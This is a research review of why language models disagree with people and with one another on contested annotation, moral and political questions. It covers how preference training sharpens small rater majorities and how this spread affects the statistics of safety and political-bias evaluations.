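The study has no human benchmark, so it can't show whether the systems disagree more than people do. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how each model interpreted the term. People given no definition might disagree just as much about whether an insult to "woke people" is hate speech.

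### Texts that divide people as well

Models may disagree because a text or a rule is ambiguous rather than because the models are defective. If so, people should disagree about it too. Nakamura and colleagues tested this explanation in their replication of 14 political science studies, using 13 models from six developers. For each study, the models and three PhD students labeled the same 100 texts under the same written rules. The students, who wrote the paper, had general training in political science but none for these tasks, and they didn't discuss difficult cases.

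The models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with the students.

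The models also had trouble with the texts the students disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues set one student aside and checked whether the other two agreed. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched that student 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 percent of the time when they didn't.

Some of this drop is automatic, because if people split evenly on a text, no label can match more than half of them. The same problem affects the results of Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025). *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* compared three models with thousands of annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Disagreement among annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model matched a given annotator, ahead of gender, race or education.

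Disagreement between models is better evidence, because models don't have to disagree about a text that divides people, but in Nakamura and colleagues' data they usually did. Even on the less reliable tasks, the models' Gini impurity rose from 0.085 on texts where the students were unanimous to 0.239 on texts that split them. The pattern also held on a task about nostalgic rhetoric, when the models were compared with the original study's coders, who had no part in the paper. The models' Gini impurity was 0.163 where those coders agreed and 0.304 where they disagreed.

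For two of the 14 studies, the researchers compared agreement within each group directly. From each study, they took the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same label:

| Group | Texts with most model agreement | Texts with least model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 98.6% | 57.1% |
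| PhD students | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Subject specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Crowd workers | 60.4% | 65.6% |

The models agreed almost as often as the students and the specialists did, even on texts chosen because they divided the models. This selection probably makes the models look more divided than they are, since some of the texts will have divided them partly by chance. But with so few texts, small differences between the groups mean little.

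### Cases that ambiguity doesn't explain

The texts that divide models are sometimes different from the ones that divide people. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), models and people judged whether passages used moral values to press a demand. Models agreed with each other more often on passages that did (43 percent) than on those that didn't (24 percent), while people did the opposite (22 and 57 percent). The paper suggests that models rely on obvious cues in the wording and people notice subtler cases. Still, a large majority of models disagreed with a large majority of people on only 12 of the 150 passages.

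The clearest evidence that models disagree with one another more than people do comes from *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026). Seven models and two human coders read descriptions of rituals and recorded whether each ritual included synchronized behavior, such as singing or dancing together. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction on moral judgments.

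| Task | Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized behavior in rituals (Goodall and colleagues) | Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Political texts that most divided the models (Nakamura and colleagues) | Pairwise agreement | 57% | 60% |
| Moral judgments (Machidon and colleagues) | Pairwise agreement | 91% | 88% |

Weak models probably account for much of the disagreement about rituals. Two of the seven models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and one of these, Llama 3.2, marked synchronized behavior as present in more than 98 percent of the cases where it was absent. Stronger models also marked absent behavior as present more often than people did. Some of the questions were hardly contested. Human coders agreed closely about synchronized singing (kappa = 0.92), so disagreement between models on that question mostly reflects mistakes.

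Machidon and colleagues put 500 short moral questions to three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The models were only slightly more uniform than people in their verdicts but often much more uniform in their reasons. When models or people judged an everyday action wrong, they chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. The average overlap between two sets of chosen principles (the share of all principles in either set that appeared in both) was 0.69 for the models and 0.42 for people.

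When judging why an excuse did or didn't release someone from a duty, four smaller open models agreed with each other 52 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for people and 77 percent for the leading models. All four belong to Google's Gemma family or build on it, so a common origin doesn't guarantee agreement.

Leading models disagree about some hard moral cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), agreement among five models (alpha) was 0.78 overall, and most of their disagreements were about cases that philosophers also dispute, such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save several others. Models can also share judgments that people don't. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, and they agreed with each other substantially more than with people.

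### Clearer instructions

If ambiguous rules cause disagreement, rewriting them should reduce it. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, the students' alpha rose to about 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B did worse, perhaps because the longer rules were harder for them to follow.

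The students had written the new rules themselves and were labeling the same texts for a second time, so part of their improvement may come from familiarity. Familiarity can't explain why the models moved closer to the students.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and had five open models judge whether chatbot responses followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," the figure was above 85 percent. Because one dissenter among five is enough to count, a typical pair of models disagreed less often than these figures suggest.

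The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, much as legal principles guide judges. One instruction favored a narrow reading of the words, and another favored the rule's broader purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no guidance. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it over the rule about humanity's benefit. He and colleagues also report more consistent judgments after using a model to rewrite the rules.

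Instructions can also produce agreement by ruling out reasonable answers. Nakamura and colleagues warn that labeling every unclear text "no," for instance, could raise agreement while making the labels less valid. They propose reporting a range instead. If *Y*ᵢ is the label of text *i* (1 or 0), and *A*ᵢ is 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one, the share of positive texts among *N* texts lies between

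(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ and (1/*N*) Σ [(1 − *A*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ].

If 30 of 100 posts are clearly hateful and another 10 are ambiguous, the share of hateful posts is between 30 and 40 percent. People identify the ambiguous posts in a random sample, and disagreement between models helps estimate how many of the remaining posts are ambiguous.

### Opposite sides of the same issue

Better labeling rules don't help when the question is which side a model takes. *MillStone* asked five models to choose a side on 107 issues from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. Each model answered 90 times per issue, 15 times for each of six prompt templates. Half of the templates presented the two positions in reverse order.

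Near-agreement among the models was about twice as common as strong disagreement. The highest and lowest shares of answers in favor were less than 10 percentage points apart on 26 issues and more than 80 points apart on 12.

Models took opposite sides almost every time on only two of the 12 issues, sanctuary cities and the US penny. Llama 3.1 8B supported keeping the penny in circulation in all of its answers, while Claude Opus 4 did so in 1.1 percent. On most of the other issues, at least one model supported a given side in exactly 83.3 or 16.7 percent of its answers, which is what a model would get if it switched sides on one of the six templates.

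Refusals explain most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4 on gun control. Haiku was in favor in 98.9 percent of its answers and Opus 4 in 14.4 percent, but Opus 4 refused to choose 83.3 percent of the time. When it did take a side, it was in favor about 86 percent of the time. Excluding refusals shrinks the gap on gun control from 84 points to about 13, and the gap on reparations for slavery from 82 points to about 30. When the researchers picked ten issues for testing four more models, they excluded those on which refusal was Opus 4's most common response.

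Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share in favor on eight of the 12 issues. It leaned toward the "pro" side on 79 percent of the full set of issues, more than any other model tested on that set. Agreement bias may therefore explain some of its differences from the other models.

Models may disagree because they split into two camps or because one model differs from the rest. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on moral questions about different countries. In 70 percent of the conflicts, the models split into two camps, often over homosexuality, abortion or divorce. Another 8 percent came from a single outlier.

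*MillStone* has no human answers for comparison. Two people with firm opposing views would also give opposite answers every time, so opposition between two models isn't in itself amplification. On medical aid in dying, the models seem to compress disagreement. They supported it in 98.9 percent of their answers on average, and any two models differed by less than 10 percentage points. The American public is much more divided, with a 71–29 split in Gallup's poll on legal euthanasia, although that question is worded somewhat differently.

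### Similar essays, opposite choices

In open-ended writing, models often resemble each other closely, as they did in Kim and colleagues' comparison of essays.

A forced choice can turn a small difference between models into complete opposition. Suppose one model leans toward a policy by 55 to 45, and another leans against it by the same margin. If each always gives its more likely answer, a 10-point difference becomes a 100-point difference. In an essay, both could recommend the same compromise, as all five of Kim and colleagues' models did in the debate about cleanliness.

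Models don't always answer alike in free text, however. The twelve models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* wrote free text and often diverged sharply. Many of the requests pushed hard for one value and ruled out caveats, so a model had to comply, refuse or ignore part of the request. Whether a prompt allows compromise may therefore matter more than whether it asks for an essay or a single letter. Asking the same models about the same issues, with prompts that allow compromise and prompts that don't, would test this explanation, but neither *MillStone* nor Kim and colleagues did so.

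## Tracing the spread to its causes in training

Training could explain why one model gives the same answer almost every time while another gives the opposite just as reliably. Several features of training might be responsible, and they predict different patterns.

### Four candidate causes

In the table, a label is a record of which of two answers a rater preferred.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Comparison that would test it |
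|---|---|---|
| Few or conflicting labels | Models trained on different raters take different sides, most often where labels are scarce or evenly split | Train copies of one model on sets of labels that differ only in size or only in how evenly they split |
| Post-training that sharpens small preferences | A model's answers are more uniform than its raters' preferences | Test one model before and after each stage of post-training |
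| Text that overstates what distinguishes groups | Personas show group gaps that are too wide, even in a base model | Compare a base model's personas with a survey, then retrain without the exaggerated text |
| Gaps in the model specification | Models disagree most where the rules are vague or contradictory | Rewrite one rule, keep the rest of the training the same, and retrain |

The causes can act together, and the existing evidence rarely separates them. Models exaggerate the distance between American parties, as measured by Jeoung and colleagues' γ, but the exaggeration could come from either the original training text or post-training. OpenAI's models broke the company's specification more often on requests where the models disagreed with each other, but harder requests could cause both the violations and the disagreement. Researchers should also exclude refusals before looking for causes,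 because a model that is close to refusing can seem to change its position when it has only stopped answering.

### How training sharpens a small preference

The sharpening hypothesis is the easiest to work out mathematically. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

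P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If raters prefer A by 55 to 45, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Training then adjusts the model's answer probabilities, π(*y*), to maximize

Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − *β* Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, π_ref, and *β* sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. At the maximum, *r*(*y*) − *β* ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting some probability from one answer to another would raise the total. Solving for π(*y*) gives

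π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

With two answers, the model's odds of choosing A are

π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × (0.55/0.45)^(1/*β*).

Training therefore raises the raters' odds to the power 1/*β*. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result and puts the usual *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is 10 to 100. With a *β* of 0.05, odds of 1.22 become about 55, and a model that started out evenly divided now answers A about 98 percent of the time.

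The result also depends on the starting model, so two developers with identical labels could end up with very different models. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a model reproduces the raters' split only if *β* is 1 and the starting model has no preference. If the starting model answered B 98 percent of the time, training with a *β* of 0.05 would bring it to answering A only about 53 percent of the time.

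### Opposite answers from one population

The formula uses the preferences in the training labels, which may not match those of the population. Suppose two developers each collect 100 labels at random from people who prefer A by 55 to 45. Each developer has about a 13 percent chance of getting a strict majority for B, and sharpening then pushes that developer's model toward B. The chance of opposite majorities falls quickly as the developers collect more labels:

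| Labels per developer | Chance of a majority for B | Chance that two developers get opposite majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 29% |
| 100 | 13% | 22% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | about 0.1% |

A bare majority has a weaker effect than a clear one. With a *β* of 0.05, labels that favor B by 51 to 49 produce a model that answers B 69 percent of the time, and a 55 to 45 split raises that to 98 percent.

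The same mechanism can thus make each model's answers uniform while making different models disagree. It could also make a single model's answers vary with the wording of the question. If the reward difference favored A by 0.1 for one paraphrase and B by 0.1 for another, the model would answer A 88 percent of the time to the first and 12 percent of the time to the second.

This illustration rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the starting model has no preference between them, and that training reaches the exact maximum. It also assumes that the reward model fits the labels for this one question perfectly and learns nothing about it from other questions. Real reward models learn from many topics, so labels about assisted suicide could affect the score of an answer about euthanasia. That would make chance majorities on a single question less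 important.

The two developers also have to sample raters independently, but in practice they may use the same datasets or train on another model's output. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on answers to ordinary test questions, such as math problems, from models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' leanings, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. Models with a common teacher may therefore agree for reasons unrelated to how many labels each developer collected.

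### What the reward model does with disagreement

Sharpening does little harm if raters disagree only because some of them make mistakes, since, as Slocum and colleagues point out, overweighting the majority can then filter out errors. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in two large sets of labels had other causes. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the pairs in one set and 24 percent in the other. More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved factors such as the length or complexity of an answer, or an ambiguous request.

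Those are mostly differences of taste in how an assistant should write, so they are weak evidence of how often raters disagree over politics or morality. But they show that reward models can miss real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict scores from 1 to 5. It scored the preferred answer 1.57 points higher when raters agreed and 1.22 points higher when they disagreed. In every standard reward model, the size of the preference identified disputed pairs no better than chance.

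Developers often combine raters' choices by majority vote before training, which also sharpens the split. If 80 percent of people prefer A and five raters judge each pair, A wins the majority vote about 94 percent of the time. The reward model then learns from a 94–6 split, and reinforcement learning sharpens it further.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which answer wins when a reward model learns from people who want different things. It is the one with the highest Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. The winner can be an answer that few people like best. Suppose people can choose between yes, no and a balanced survey of both views:

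- 45 percent rank them yes, survey, no.
- 35 percent rank them no, survey, yes.
- 20 percent rank them survey, yes, no.

The survey beats yes by 55 to 45 and no by 65 to 35, so its Borda count is 0.60, compared with 0.55 for yes and 0.35 for no. If *β* is 0.05 and the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, the trained model would give the survey about 94 percent of the time, although only a fifth of people ranked it first. This may be one reason models settle on hedged answers, as they did in Kim and colleagues' comparison of essays.

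Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, so that an answer some raters love and others hate gets a wider distribution than one everybody finds mediocre. Zhang and colleagues developed the idea further. Given a disputed pair of answers and an undisputed one, their best version would identify the disputed pair about 65 percent of the time. That is a real improvement on the 50 percent expected from guessing, but it would still miss many disputes.

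### Tests of sharpening

Liu and colleagues' main experiment is the closest test of the hypothesis. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They wrote 25 versions of each training question and built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set.

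On questions covered in training, all the models leaned further toward the more common side than their training data did. Liu and colleagues call this amplification, but they compare the models with their training data rather than with people. The effect persisted when they used the models' full answer probabilities and when they repeated the training with other random seeds. On questions not covered in training, the models moved in the same direction, but less, and the effect leveled off once about 70 percent of the data favored one side.

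The formula correctly predicts one of their results. If labels split evenly, the reward difference is zero and the model should keep its initial preference. Liu and colleagues trained models that already leaned toward one party on balanced data, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model and has the same theoretical optimum. The models stayed close to where they started. A strongly partisan model returned to neutral only when the data contained a clear majority of the other party's answers.

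Two other results don't fit the formula. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, sharpened preferences strongly, although it uses no reward and in theory should reproduce the mixture of answers in its data. The excess lean was also smaller when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, than when it ended with supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization. GRPO rewards a model for answers that score better than others it has just generated, so the model has little to learn from once nearly all those answers are the same. The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training can stop well before that point or sharpen answers in other ways.

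When the models reasoned before answering, their lean moved close to the mixture in the data. Researchers who test only direct answers could therefore overestimate how much sharpening users of a reasoning model would see.

Comparisons of existing models also suggest that post-training is only part of the explanation. Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with one model in each pair further trained on human or AI preferences. This training lowered a measure of how much simulated people differed in their color associations by about 0.5, while the human value was 15.8. Most of the models without preference training also fell well short of the human value, so something earlier in training, or the way the researchers simulated people, must account for much of the shortfall.

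When people in the same study judged how similar various politicians or animals were, they were more likely to hold several distinct concepts of a politician (0.69) than of an animal (0.43). The models generally showed no such difference. Murthy and colleagues speculate that preference training targets political subjects more heavily, but they didn't test this.

Preference training may also affect some topics differently from others. In Moore and colleagues' comparison of related questions, the average inconsistency of Llama 3's base version ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 across topics, and the post-trained version's ranged from 0 to 0.45. Uneven sharpening would produce this pattern if the reward favored one side throughout some topics but switched sides between related questions on others. Training that taught the model to draw finer distinctions on some topics would also produce it.

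### Is the penalty to blame?

Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. attribute the loss of minority views to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing average reward causes the loss and that the penalty only limits it.

The formula supports that argument when the starting model is evenly divided. Without a penalty, the model gets the most reward by always giving the majority's answer, however small the majority. A larger *β* preserves more variety, but the penalty does this only by keeping the model close to its starting point, so a developer who wants varied answers also has to accept the starting model's biases.

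Slocum and colleagues separate the two effects. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses one setting, *α*, to reward variety and another, *β*, to keep the model close to the starting one. The optimum becomes

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(*β*/*α*) · *p*^(1/*α*),

where *p* is the share of raters who prefer answer *y*. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.05, a 55–45 preference among raters stays 55–45 if the start is even. If the starting model answers B 98 percent of the time, the result is still about 50–50. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method produced more varied text with less loss of quality than raising the temperature did. However, quality fell when *α* was high, and the best results came from settings well short of a proportional match.

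Xiao and colleagues' remedy also trains the model to match the reward model's preferences. It reduced the mismatch between the two by 29 percent in Llama 2 7B and 41 percent in a smaller model. But a closer match didn't always make the output more varied. With *β* at 0.1, the entropy of Llama's output was 0.82 to 0.90 under the new method and 0.92 under standard training. The researchers also compared whole responses rather than opinions, and a long response is less probable than a short one whatever it says. Some of the extreme preferences they found in the starting model may therefore reflect differences in length.

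### Sports teams and political answers

A small amount of further training can undo some of the uniformity. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to name a favorite sports team, one on 99 examples with teams from the American South and the other on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

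Terry asked the models to rate nine political subjects from 0 to 9 and recorded the probabilities of the most likely ratings. For eight of the nine, the original model put more than 95 percent of the probability on a single number. Both new models spread the probability more widely, and their answers were similar. They often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, while the original model rated it at 5. Both also became more supportive of the Second Amendment, usually a conservative position, while supporting abortion, usually a liberal one.

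The regional associations of the teams can't explain a change that both models shared. The original model tended to deny having opinions, and every training example gave a definite preference, so Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions at all. The training may also have made the models less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, one reply was that marriage equality is a basic human right, and another was that the answer should have been 9.

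Training a third copy on about 100 short factual answers would help separate the two explanations. If its political answers also spread out, the cause would probably be general damage from the training; if not, learning to state preferences would be the better explanation. Terry trained each model only once and had no human benchmark. The study therefore shows that run-to-run spread can grow after narrow training, but not that the new models amplify human disagreement. It also doesn't test the effect of scarce political data, because none of the added data was political.

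### Choosing answers that divide raters less

A developer can also take account of disagreement after training. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidate answers and choose among them with a score that penalizes disagreement:

*V* = −(1/*k*) ln(average of exp(−*k* × rating)).

A larger *k* gives more weight to the lowest ratings. Suppose half the raters give one answer a 10 and half give it a 4, while all of them give a second answer a 6.5. The first answer has the higher average, 7, but when *k* is 1 its score is only 4.7, so the method picks the second. Another version picks the least disputed of the candidates whose scores are close to the best.

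Zou and colleagues tested the method on prompts from MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, using different raters to help choose the answers and to judge the results. Compared with choosing the highest average, the two-step version raised the mean rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and lowered the standard deviation between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.65. Part of that larger drop probably comes from how the prompts were selected. The researchers picked them because raters disagreed about the original answer, so almost any replacement would tend to divide raters less.

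The *DARC* results show that a model can often produce a less divisive answer than the one with the highest average score. This reduces disagreement about the model's answers, but the results don't show that the answers themselves become more varied. Picking the least disputed candidate every time could make them more uniform, and on a contested question it might mean choosing a bland answer over a clear one.

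### Does thinner training data increase the spread?

Nobody appears to have shown that a model's answers spread more widely when there is less training data on a topic, though the idea is plausible. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified 223,736 English documents from the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model. Only 5,146, or 2.3 percent, leaned left or right, so a typical contested question may have had very few examples.

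Their main result is that, across eight policy areas, the stance of the training documents had an average correlation of 0.88 with the stance of the models. Law and order had the weakest stance in most of the datasets, and most of the models also took their weakest position on it. The researchers measured stance as the difference between the numbers of supporting and opposing documents divided by their total, so ten documents on each side give the same score of zero as ten thousand. The weak position on law and order therefore suggests that conflicting data matters, but it isn't evidence about the effect of scarce data. Even the link to conflict is tentative, because the study covered only eight policy areas and didn't change the data experimentally.

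Banyas and colleagues also suggest that models give less consistent facts on topics such as housing costs because many sources on them differ. They didn't examine the training data, however.

*Formality is Favored* (2024) varied the data, using biographies that contained conflicting information. It reports that models had almost no preference between two kinds of source when equal amounts of other data supported each, and increasingly preferred the better-supported kind as the balance shifted. An average preference near the middle could mean that a model was undecided about each fact, or that it firmly chose one source for some facts and the other source for the rest. Only the second possibility would fit the idea that sharpening turns chance differences into firm answers.

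Any test also has to allow for randomness in training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instructions with three random seeds and measured their cognitive biases. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Two models can therefore differ even if they learned from the same labels.

Liu and colleagues' design could be adapted into a direct test. Researchers would choose 200 contested questions with two answers each and collect 1,000 labels per question from people. They would randomly assign each question to have 20, 100 or 1,000 of its labels used in training, so that questions with few labels wouldn't tend to be harder or more divisive. Adding unrelated examples would keep the total amount of training equal. They would train several models on separate random samples of the labels, and retrain some of them on the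 same sample with new random seeds.

If a lack of labels causes disagreement between models, models trained on separate samples should take opposite sides more often as the number of labels falls, and the increase should be larger than new seeds alone can explain. With a 55–45 split, the rate of opposite majorities in the illustration is about 22 percent for 100 labels and 0.1 percent for 1,000, so the difference would be easy to detect. A second experiment would fix the number of labels and vary how evenly they split, to separate the effect of having few labels from the effect of conflicting ones. Both experiments should also measure how much each model's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of the question, because models trained on few labels could disagree with each other even if each one were consistent.

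## Using contested questions in safety evaluations

A safety evaluation often turns many answers into one score, such as the share of responses that treat both sides of a political issue fairly. On contested questions, that score can change with the wording, the test or the judge model, even if the model being tested stays the same.

### How spread distorts a score

Aldahoul and colleagues found an extreme case in the base version of Mistral Nemo. It supported every survey proposal when "support" came before "oppose" in the options, and opposed every proposal when the order was reversed. An evaluator who used only one order would have reported unanimous support or unanimous opposition.

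Post-trained models answer more consistently. The researchers reworded the instruction that introduced 92 survey items, for example by asking models to "imagine" rather than "pretend" that they were voters. Across 33 models, the answers under the old and new wordings had an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. If a model supports half the items under both wordings, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 14 of its 92 answers changed. That may hardly affect its overall political lean, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Such changes can skew the results of a safety test much more easily if it has only three questions per topic.

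A new model version can also seem to have different values when the evidence is ambiguous. Aldahoul and colleagues had three judge models label ChatGPT's responses in real political conversations as liberal, conservative or neutral. The liberal share exceeded the conservative share by 8.6 percentage points for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and by about 9.5 points for the June version, so the lean looks almost unchanged. But the share of responses that took either side fell from 25 to 13 percent. GPT-4 was more balanced than the June version of GPT-3.5, with a lean of 2.1 points, but less neutral, since it took a side in 22 percent of its responses.

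These versions had also answered different users' questions, which may explain some of the differences. Giving every version the same prompts would remove that problem. The test date also matters. Fortune (2025) describes a study of about 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 US presidential election, in which the traits that models associated with the candidates shifted over time.

The judge models add their own disagreement. Aldahoul and colleagues' three judges had an average kappa of only 0.38, and all three agreed on 52 to 64 percent of responses, depending on which model had written them. If a judge misreads one response in ten at random, two runs of a perfectly consistent model will appear to disagree 18 percent of the time.

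### Why 2,000 answers can be worth 110

Running each question many times makes an evaluation look larger than it is. Suppose it has *k* questions and *m* runs per question. Each answer has variance *σ*², two answers to the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, and answers to different questions are independent. The average of the *m* answers to one question then has a variance of

(1/*m*²)[*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²] = (*σ*²/*m*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

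The term *mσ*² adds up the variances of the single answers, and *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² adds up the covariances between them. Averaging over *k* questions divides the result by *k*. If all *km* answers were independent, the variance would be *σ*²/(*km*), so the correlation multiplies it by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. With 100 questions, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1. The 2,000 answers therefore carry about as much information as 110 independent ones.

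A correlation of 0.9 means that 90 percent of the variance lies between questions and 10 percent between runs. A model would have this correlation if, for half the questions, it said yes in about 97 percent of runs and, for the other half, it said no equally often. Many of the models in earlier sections were at least that repetitive.

The table uses the same correlation and gives 95 percent margins of error for a score near 50 percent:

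| Questions | Runs per question | Total answers | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | ±9.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 110 | ±9.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 111 | ±9.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 220 | ±6.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2.2 |

The effective sample size can't exceed *k*/*ρ*, which is 111 here, however many runs the evaluator adds. Treating the 2,000 answers to 100 questions as independent would give a margin of error of 2.2 points instead of 9.3.

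This calculation assumes that the questions represent a larger set, such as all contested policy issues, as most evaluations intend. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 questions exactly as worded, differences between questions no longer add error, and running each one 20 times gives a margin of about 0.7 points.

Extra wordings help more than extra runs in either case. Suppose questions account for 60 percent of the variance, wordings for 30 percent and runs for 10 percent. Two runs of one wording then have a correlation of 0.9, while answers to two different wordings of a question have a correlation of only 0.6. Replacing 20 runs of one wording with one run of each of 20 wordings raises the effective sample size from 110 to 161. For an evaluator interested only in these 100 questions, however worded, the same change cuts the margin of error from 5.4 points to 1.4. If the results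 are meant to apply to other questions, adding new questions helps most. Some repeated runs are still needed to measure run-to-run spread or find rare answers.

### Models that take sides when they judge

The role that a model plays can matter as much as the wording. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models about 900 questions that divide people, ranging from moral dilemmas and politics to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They used the models in several ways:

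- **Answering.** The model reasoned about the question in free text, then agreed, disagreed or called it debatable.
- **Judging a pair.** The model read two short arguments for opposite answers and picked one or declared a tie.
- **Scoring separately.** The model gave each argument a score from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- **Debating.** Two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

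The models were usually neutral when answering controversial public questions. Their neutrality fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when they judged pairs, by 46 to 68 points when they scored arguments separately, and by 35 to 75 points in debates. On moral dilemmas, judging pairs reduced neutrality by 34 to 69 points.

Developers use judge models to choose between answers during post-training, and some researchers propose using debates between models to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. A judge that nearly always picks a winner turns an evenly divided question into a firm preference, which training can then strengthen.

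Some of the drop comes from the tasks themselves. The judging instructions mentioned helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so a model could treat a question as debatable and still choose the better essay. The models' neutrality when answering also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o often picked a side when it had no explicit neutral option.

The choice of judge affected the debate results much more than the choice of debaters did. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11 percent of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65 percent, regardless of which of the five models debated. An evaluator who switched from Haiku to Llama could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the debaters had become more balanced.

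For questions with known human answers, Radharapu and colleagues found that more decisive judges were further from the human split. Much of this result is arithmetic, as it was for Russo and colleagues' dilemmas, because the benchmark includes only questions on which at most 70 percent of people gave the same answer.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. OpenAI wrote five questions per topic, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one.

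| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| Wordings | Two opposing requests per pair | Five political slants per topic |
| Refusals | A separate rate | One of five kinds of bias, counted only if unjustified |
| Main grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |

OpenAI's test checks whether answers stay equally objective when questions are slanted, and Anthropic's checks whether both sides get help of similar depth and quality. Neither test measures wording spread across paraphrases. One of OpenAI's neutral questions is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a slanted one is about the biggest costs of an open border, so good answers to the two will differ.

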